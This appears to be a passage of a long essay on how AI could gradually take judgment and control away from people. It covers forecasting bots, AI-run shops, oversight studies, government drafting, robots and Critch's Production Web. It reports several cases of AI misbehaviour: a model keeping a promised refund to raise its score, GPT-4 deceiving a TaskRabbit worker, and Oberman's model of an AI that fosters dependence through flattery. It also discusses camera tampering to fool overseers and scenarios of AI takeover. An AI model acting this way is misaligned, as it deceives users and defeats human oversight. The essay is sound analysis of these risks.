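These invented numbers illustrate why she could lose most of her influence at the second step, even though her title, legal powers and signature stay the same. If the 100 recommendations she reads are typical and she changes 10 of them, she would also have changed about 90 of the other 900 had she read them. Anyone looking only at the records would find that she overruled the AI in 1% of cases and might conclude that she and the AI almost always agree.

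An adviser can also gain influence by choosing which options the decision-maker considers. If an AI cuts 300 job applicants to a shortlist of five, the manager makes the final choice, but the AI has already rejected the other 295.

Letting AI decide individual cases matters less if people keep control of the criteria. A minister who decides that grants should go to poor regions, and can check that they do, has more influence than an official who reads every file. She loses that influence if AI also proposes the criteria and she can't independently check whether they work. A government that kept officials to sign decisions, but no staff who could do the work behind them, might be unable to take those decisions back from AI.

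### Trust without a test

Beliefs about AI can also create the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Directors who think a rival's AI makes better decisions may hand their own decisions to AI, whether or not they are right. So AI may only have to seem competent before people delegate judgment to it.

People sometimes trust machines too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it forecast better than they did. But this caution depends on seeing the mistakes. A poor forecast is obvious once the date has passed, but people may never notice a poor decision about a school, so misplaced trust could last longest where judgment matters most.

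Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a government may hand over judgment to a system with very little ability. From the mid-2010s, an automated system took welfare recipients' annual income, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be illegal.

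The Robodebt system only did arithmetic, so officials can stop exercising judgment even without advanced AI. But Australians had courts, journalists and eventually a royal commission, and the government ended the scheme and repaid the money. The case is therefore evidence about how delegation starts, and also evidence that a government can reverse it.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasting is the easiest part of judgment to test, because a forecast, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, can be checked against the outcome. AI has quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means that the bots lost. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in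 summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but it doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an organisation that picked its AI forecaster carelessly could do much worse than one that chose from the top ten.

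Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test, reported in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won it, AFP reported.

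These results give a manager reason to take AI's predictions seriously, perhaps more seriously than her own. They are weaker evidence that AI should make her decisions. In a contest, someone has already chosen the question and defined what counts as an answer. A minister has to work out which questions matter, predict what would happen under each policy when she can only try one, and decide whose interests come first. Even if she knew for certain that closing a school would save £2 million and add 20 minutes to 300 children's journeys, she would still have to decide whether the saving justified the longer journeys.

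### AI behind the counter

Running a business requires forecasting and many other kinds of judgment, and it produces a profit or loss within weeks. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the AI model Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

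By December 2025, newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the AI check costs before it quoted a price. Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, but that AI approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

*The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom and lost more than $1,000. Reporters persuaded the AI to give goods away, including a PlayStation, and used a forged document to convince it that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The AI was much better at ordering snacks than at knowing whose instructions counted, which is part of a manager's judgment.

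Simulated businesses allow longer tests. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its final balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026, a record at the time, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model promised one customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, which raised its score.

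Companies have released much stronger models since these trials, so the errors are a poor guide to what AI would do now. The kept refund is a more lasting concern, because it came from the AI pursuing its measured goal well. An owner who looked only at the balance would have had good reason to give that AI more authority.

### From doing the work to watching it

Established companies have mostly moved people into supervision. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that workers using generative AI increasingly oversaw a process instead of carrying it out. Lawyers reviewed clauses that AI had found, and some customer service staff watched a bot talk to customers. The researchers saw no significant layoffs linked to these uses. They studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed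 executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

Some companies limited what the AI could decide. One technology firm used a language model to work out what a customer was asking, but had a simpler program send a fixed reply, because managers couldn't predict what the model would write. At the drug company BMS, AI helped assemble documents for regulators. Armstrong and Shah concluded that only experienced staff could use it safely, because a novice couldn't tell whether the output was right.

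Supervision preserves human influence only if supervisors have the time and knowledge to disagree. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. The MIT interviews ended before most firms had much experience with AI agents, so they can't show how well supervision works when each person supervises many agents.

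Anthropic is a later and more extreme example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents, which means they judge a summary of the work rather than the work itself.

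*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human. This could mean that people still make the important decisions, or that they are clicking through approvals as fast as they can. Either way, the delays give the company a reason to let agents proceed without asking.

Anthropic builds and sells the AI, so its staff are probably unusually willing to rely on it. But its customers describe a milder version of the same change. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. Inside Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy. So far, then, handing work to AI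 has made human judgment more valuable there, as the economists' bottleneck argument predicts.

### Advice that people like

Private conversations with AI show what people hand over when no employer tells them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of disempowering patterns in real conversations with an AI. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for these patterns, from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

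The ratings covered the danger that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. For example, some users asked what to say to a partner at every turn and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. Asking for help with a spreadsheet didn't count, nor did losing a skill unrelated to the user's values.

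Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe forms were rarer. Counting moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. These figures measure potential; signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates of both could be higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

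In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have come to trust AI more, or the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

Users rated conversations with disempowering potential positively more often than average. Those who showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ones, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This supports the idea that seeming competent can be enough for people to defer to an AI, at least for personal advice. It is less clear whether a finance director would defer in the same way, since the study covers only consumer accounts on one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately.

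### Losing control through advice alone

In August 2026 the mathematician Adam Oberman worked out how an AI that can do nothing but give advice might gain control over someone who is always free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, represents the person's reliance as *ε*, the fraction of the time that they do what the AI recommends. The rest of the time they do what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice, reliance changes as follows:

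*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

Here *δ* is how fast reliance fades, and *η* is how strongly the latest message builds it. The AI's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which leaves *η* at zero, or a slightly less helpful one that encourages dependence, perhaps through flattery. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but under the model's assumptions, users who rely more on the AI will give its later answers more approval.

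In Oberman's example, an AI that encourages a new user's dependence loses 0.1 units of approval in that round. The user's reliance rises by 0.01 and doesn't fade, so the AI gains 0.01 units in every later round. The AI values approval in each round 5% less than in the round before. With that discount, the later gains from encouraging dependence in the first round total about 0.097 units in a 15-round relationship, slightly less than the loss, and 0.102 in a 16-round one. The AI's best strategy is therefore honest helpfulness over 15 rounds and some manipulation over 16, although the AI and its goal are the same in both cases.

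If the relationship has no end, the AI does best by encouraging dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice almost half the time, and then being as helpful as possible. An AI that discounts later approval by only 1% a round would keep encouraging dependence until reliance reached about 90%. A test before release could miss this, because each message looks harmless and reliance starts at zero.

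Oberman also compares two protections. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Wiping the AI's influence often enough, for example by deleting its memory of the user, can remove the incentive to encourage dependence. Neither undoes the effects of advice the user has already followed, and both give up some of the benefits of a good adviser. A cap on reliance also seems hard to enforce, because it depends on changing users' habits, which is harder for a company than deleting a chat history.

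The result depends on several simplifications. Users in the model either obey or ignore the AI. They never use its advice to form a better plan of their own, though good advisers usually help people do this. Their values and unaided abilities stay the same. Control means what users could still secure if the AI gave the worst possible advice, so someone with a kind and excellent adviser can lose control while their life improves. The AI also has to find the strategy that earns the most approval over a whole relationship. A system trained only on reactions to single answers might never find it, though *Who's in Charge?* suggests that such reactions can already favour dependence.

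Oberman concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, "not intelligence". That seems right within the model, where the AI needs no skill at science, hacking or war. A real AI adviser would also have to be useful enough for people to keep consulting it, as most chatbots already are.

### Ministers, drafts and shortlists

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister, but legal power stayed with him. The decree on Diella's role made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella had started that January as an assistant on a government website, where it helped people obtain documents. Rama said it would free public tenders from corruption and that decisions on them would move to it step by step. Reuters noted that the government had given no details of human oversight.

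That December, a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that the original promise was weak, because an AI that awards contracts could still favour the friends of whoever writes its instructions. Diella's title implied more ability than it had shown, and its appointment is better evidence of what a government thinks voters will welcome than of AI holding power.

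In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates said that AI would help write and amend its laws, with a target of making the process 70% faster. A much smaller case from Brazil is better documented. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a law so that residents wouldn't have to pay for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário chose the subject and elected councillors voted on the text, but ChatGPT had added provisions he hadn't asked for, including a deadline for replacing the meters, and the councillors approved these without knowing they came from an AI.

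The United States has gone further with routine regulation. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules and had already used it for an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, the department's top lawyer said it didn't need perfect or even very good rules, only ones that were "good enough". If officials apply that standard to transport safety, AI could start drafting law long before it can do so well. Officials must still sign the rules, and the public can usually comment on them first.

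AI may have the most influence where it seems to do only preparatory work. In 2025 a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and flagged more than 2,000. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. The department said its staff had reviewed the decisions, and the tool's developer said nobody should simply do what it recommended. But flagged contracts faced a review that others did not, so the output of an unreliable tool was already determining where officials looked.

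As far as the public record shows, none of these governments has handed AI the final decision on a major policy. They use it for advice or first drafts. A first draft can become the default without any announcement if the officials who receive it have too little time to write another.

### Duties to keep people in charge

Laws already slow this process. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions made solely by machines. A company might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court partly closed this loophole in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The court thereby recognised that influence can pass to the adviser even when someone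 else formally decides.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare. The people overseeing the AI must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Organisations must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for many uses. One reason was competition, the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken such rules.

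Requiring human oversight doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He suggested requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For the grants official, that could mean slipping 50 deliberately bad recommendations into her year's work and counting how many she changes. If she catches only five, she isn't in charge of the decisions, even though the law has kept her in her job.

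*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* includes a simulation in which giving people ways to contest AI's decisions delays an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but doesn't prevent it. These dates depend on assumptions that nobody has tested against real institutions. The forecast is less useful than the paper's proposal to reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI decides better, so that people keep the ability to deliberate. For much the same reason, armies and airlines make people practise skills they rarely use.

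Developers can also build limits into the AI. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down and would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

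Microsoft could lose customers over such a code if rival models finish more tasks by ignoring obstacles, or gain customers who have had an agent delete something important. The code would make a human veto more dependable, because the AI wouldn't resist it. But a model that puts human control first would presumably still obey a manager who tells it to stop asking for her approval.

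## Whether robots are needed

When officials approve whatever an AI recommends, people still have to drive the lorries, mend the pumps and make the arrests, because software can't do these things itself. AI may not need robots if it can tell people what to do, and people could keep working while losing all say over the work's purpose. But people who do essential physical work can also stop doing it, and AI may be unable to take that power away without machines to replace them.

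### Taking orders from software

In AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and AI decides what they do, perhaps step by step. For example, technicians at a repair company might wear a camera and an earpiece. The AI looks at the boiler, tells the technician which valve to close, orders the part and picks the next house. The technicians keep their jobs and may earn more, since each finishes more repairs, but they have no influence over which customers the company serves or what it charges.

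Companies have used simple software to manage and dismiss workers for years. In 2019 The Verge, a technology news site, published documents showing that Amazon had dismissed about 300 workers at a Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for working too slowly. Software tracked each worker's pace and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said supervisors could overrule it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers accused of fraud. A European Union directive now requires a human to make such decisions on digital labour platforms, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for member states to put it into national law.

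Police have taken direction from software too. Chinese government documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists describe a week in June 2017 when a data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. The system needed no robots because police officers acted on its lists.

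None of this software was very capable, and people chose its goals in every case. These cases are good evidence that people will obey a machine, but not that anyone in charge has lost control. AI agents that hire people for their own purposes would be closer to a loss of control, but so far they are mostly a curiosity. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to block bots by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands, opened in February 2026, but a Wired reporter who signed up found mainly publicity work for AI start-ups.

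### People who can refuse

In May 1974, striking workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply to bring down a government in which unionists and nationalists shared power. The government fell within two weeks. Paramilitaries helped by blocking roads, but the strikers' main strength was that the British army couldn't run the power stations without them. American air traffic controllers were less successful when they went on strike in 1981. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going.

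Even without robots, AI could make power workers as replaceable as the controllers. Suppose a country can keep its power stations running for four weeks after the staff walk out. If replacements take two years to train, the strike will probably succeed. If an AI talking through an earpiece can get soldiers doing the job after two weeks, the government can replace the strikers before the power fails. AI-directed labour therefore weakens physical workers' leverage even while it keeps them employed. It could also hide the purpose of their work. A driver who delivers a sealed crate and doesn't know what the other drivers are carrying can't object to what the crates are for.

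Being needed has not always protected people. Caribbean slave-owners depended entirely on enslaved workers, yet Haiti's slave revolt was the only one that founded a state. But the owners relied on human guards and soldiers, so some people always held power. Humanity as a whole would keep some control as long as using force required people.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Sometimes a whole unit refuses an order, as in August 1991, when the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. One person's refusal is often not enough, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese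 government imprisoned him and used the army anyway.

Some of the people who might refuse to use military force work at desks, and software could replace them without any robots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Instead of following procedure, he judged the report a false alarm, and he was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to see AI, which is faster and perhaps cheaper, as the responsible choice for such roles. An army could therefore lose some of its most important human judgment even if all its soldiers were still human. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want its enemies, too,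 to keep people in command.

### Armed force in Christiano's scenarios

Readers of *What failure looks like* have disagreed about whether it involves armed machines. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording misled people, and pointed to a Vox article that described the first scenario as ending in human irrelevance, not extinction. He argued that both scenarios end with AI controlling armed force that people couldn't defeat even if they united, and that readers needed to know this to understand the outcome.

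Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about the end state and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he expected people to lose before robots could beat a united humanity, because humanity isn't united and there are easier ways to lose than a war. Emphasizing robots might also make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time.

He agreed that robot armies are important in part II, where AI systems seek influence for themselves. In part I, where people have only failed to specify the right goals, he didn't see them as a short-term concern, because developers could train AI to take actions it predicts will lead to videos people find acceptable. Nobody would approve a video of robots killing people, but the deeper problem would be too complicated for people to see on any video.

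Shulman objected that AI might tamper with the camera, a danger Christiano had himself described. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering would first produce hints that a weaker AI could catch, so developers could train the behaviour out. He expected this approach to fail eventually, but quite late.

The two agree more than they appear to in the exchange, since both expect machines to hold the decisive force eventually. Christiano thinks people's last real chance to act comes before then. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait for robot armies before worrying, even though the loss of control might not become permanent without them.

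### Robots at work in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reported in September 2026 that the number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most follow fixed routines, such as welding the same joint on one car after another. They replace people where a firm can arrange everything around the machine.

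A few factories are already highly automated. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that could run unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi says its Beijing factory, which opened in 2024, can make 10 million phones a year on lines that run around the clock with hardly any production workers. People still design and repair such lines and make many of their parts.

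Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people, but estimates of how many have been shipped differ. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts the world total for the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. An industry official quoted by Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, said China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same months. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's figure of more than 38,000 for the first three quarters. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

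Far fewer humanoids do useful work. *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that 20,000 were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand are working. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the industry, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer.

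BMW Group has published figures from a longer trial at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. Those hours equal about 25 weeks of five ten-hour shifts. In August 2026 a BMW manager said of the robots at Spartanburg that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids a possible "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs.

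Robots are quickly getting faster at narrow tasks. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and that a Figure humanoid sorting packages was about four times slower. By May, a newer model nearly matched a human intern in a ten-hour contest staged by Figure (ProPakistani, *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game*, 2026). *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (Xinhua, 2026) reports similar progress on single tasks, though one manufacturer said its robots couldn't yet run a whole production process without people. Homes are much harder. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen.

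| Task | Success rate | Speed against a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% as fast | Rivière and Denain |
| Sorting packages for ten hours | Not given | 2.83 seconds each, against 2.79 | ProPakistani |
| Separating one type of fabric | 97% | Not given | Xinhua |
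| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | As little as 12.9 seconds, against 18 | Xinhua |
| Chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% | Not given | Salvador |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments attempted | Not given | Rivière and Denain |

Most of these figures come from the companies that make the robots. Short trials also reveal little about rare failures. Xinhua reports that a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, but a robot that fails once in 760 tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing that. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, treats 99.9% reliability as the minimum requirement, and said in July that no AI model controlling robots at a customer's site had reached it alone (Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026)). To reach that level, Nomagic adds older software that catches errors.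 In December HumanoidMegaHub reported that another company, RoboForce, had reached 99.9%.

The jobs that would give strikers the most power are mostly hard for robots to do. A power engineer repairing storm damage meets a different problem every time, and the site can't be prepared for a robot in advance. Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects, because a vehicle can be ten centimetres off course without harm. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and mining companies use thousands of driverless trucks.

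### Drones, soldiers and police

Armies may automate force before households can automate chores, because destroying a building is easier than making a bed. In Ukraine, pilots guide most attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that software able to steer the drone over the last stretch raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit could then destroy the same number of targets with about a fifth as many flights.

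AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them and made nearly two million drones in all. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. A person still usually picks the target, and other people launch, repair and transport the drones. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in December 2024 using only drones and ground robots, but people controlled these remotely. Those operators were safer than infantry, but they were just as able to refuse orders.

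A government that wanted to stop depending on its soldiers would therefore need accurate weapons and machines that could choose targets, maintain the weapons and do police work. Police officers search flats, separate suspects from crowds and hold people without killing them, in surroundings as varied as the homes where Figure's robots failed 44% of the time. Drones without any of these skills could still help a ruler govern by terror. But a ruler who can only watch people and kill them may have trouble making them work, and the ruler needs their work until robots can replace them.

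AI surveillance could reduce the number of loyal people a government needs. If AI reads everyone's messages and this lets 10,000 officers find every organiser of a revolt, the government no longer has to recruit 200,000 officers from the population it oppresses. It could choose the 10,000 for loyalty and pay them very well. But they would still be people, and they would have more power over the ruler than ordinary police have now.

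### When robots build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect AI to transform the physical economy in three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took five years, output would grow by nearly 60% a year. In the second, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, the whole system could double about once a year. In the third, very small machines that build things from molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

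At its current rate of growth, the number of industrial robots would take about eight years to double, and the International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to rise only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates assume AI that can do all cognitive work, so these figures don't refute them. But even if the number of working humanoids doubled every year, it would take nearly fifteen years to grow from 40,000 to a billion. Car factories could shorten this by switching to making robots, which use many of the same kinds of parts as cars.

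Readers have challenged the estimates for both the start and the end of the process. One objected that AI-directed labour could raise output much more than Davidson and Hadshar expect, because the best workers may be many times better than the average, and AI could bring everyone closer to their level. This seems more likely for jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do. A novice welder could get instructions through an earpiece but would still need a steady hand. Another reader asked why the speed at which living things reproduce should limit machines, since evolution needn't have found the fastest way to reproduce.

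The case for rapid growth also depends on robots being cheap. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's current humanoid at $130,000. At that price, a robot working ten-hour weekday shifts would pay for itself in about 20 months at human speed, or about five years at a third of human speed, not counting repairs. One Chinese maker of sewing robots estimates a payback time of 18 months. Robots are therefore beginning to make sense for some factories, but they take much longer than six weeks to pay for themselves.

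In the first phase, people build the machines that will replace them, so they have a last chance to object. Workers at Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, have already gone on strike over its robots, according to Carscoops. Such resistance may slow some countries more than others. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to develop AGI but still win the industrial race. A state that could build factories over local objections would pressure democracies to do the same.

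### How far control can slip without robots

| Stage | What AI needs | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over office work and most decisions | Software | Vote, strike or switch it off |
| AI directs physical work | Phones, cameras and willing workers | Refuse, if they know what they are part of |
| Physical workers lose their bargaining power | Fast training for replacements, or robots for some jobs | Act together before the replacements are ready |
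| Rulers no longer need soldiers and police | Machines that fight, guard, search and arrest | Stop building and repairing the machines |
| The economy runs without people | Robots that farm, build, repair and make more robots | Very little |

Relative disempowerment can go through the first three stages without robots. It could last for decades if each country feared falling behind, or if workers never managed to act together. But it would depend on people continuing to obey, so it could still end if enough of them refused.

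The last two stages require robots. Without them, a government could let some of its people starve, but it would have to keep feeding those who grew food, ran power stations and served as soldiers. Absolute and irreversible disempowerment of everyone would require robots that could do all of these jobs and repair one another. Armed machines may well arrive before robots that can maintain them, so for a time the mechanics who service them could have the power over a government that soldiers have had until now.

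## What many interacting systems can do that one cannot

An economy that runs without people needs machines that farm, build, repair and trade, but no single machine has to do all of these. Companies already divide work this way, and nobody at a car company could build a car alone. Testing AI systems one at a time might therefore miss the capability that matters most for a slow loss of control, because it could belong to thousands of fairly ordinary systems working together.

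### The Production Web

The fullest story of this kind is the Production Web, one of the seven that Martin and Clarke compared. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins when several technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff, and even settle quarrels, without them. Firms that don't rely on it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

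The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can operate without buying anything from outside. One of them also develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the workers at most of the firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

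Everyone else gets cheap goods, which makes it hard to object. The main test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be better off. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

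### Why the order hardly matters

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms' payments, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

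Such a process stays on course because something corrects any deviation, as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, competition does this. Any job that people still do slows a firm down, so a firm that automates it gains customers, and its rivals follow. If people still do three jobs, firms could automate them in six different orders, all of which end with no jobs left. Closing one firm also changes little, because its rivals take over its customers. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems won't be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

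The stories can't prove this, since Critch wrote them all to have the same ending. He also cites research showing that companies sometimes compete to be safer. The order in which jobs are automated can also affect what people can do along the way. If software replaces managers ten years before robots replace electricians, people could still cut the power during those ten years, but they may have no such period if the robots come first.

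### What the parts and the whole must do

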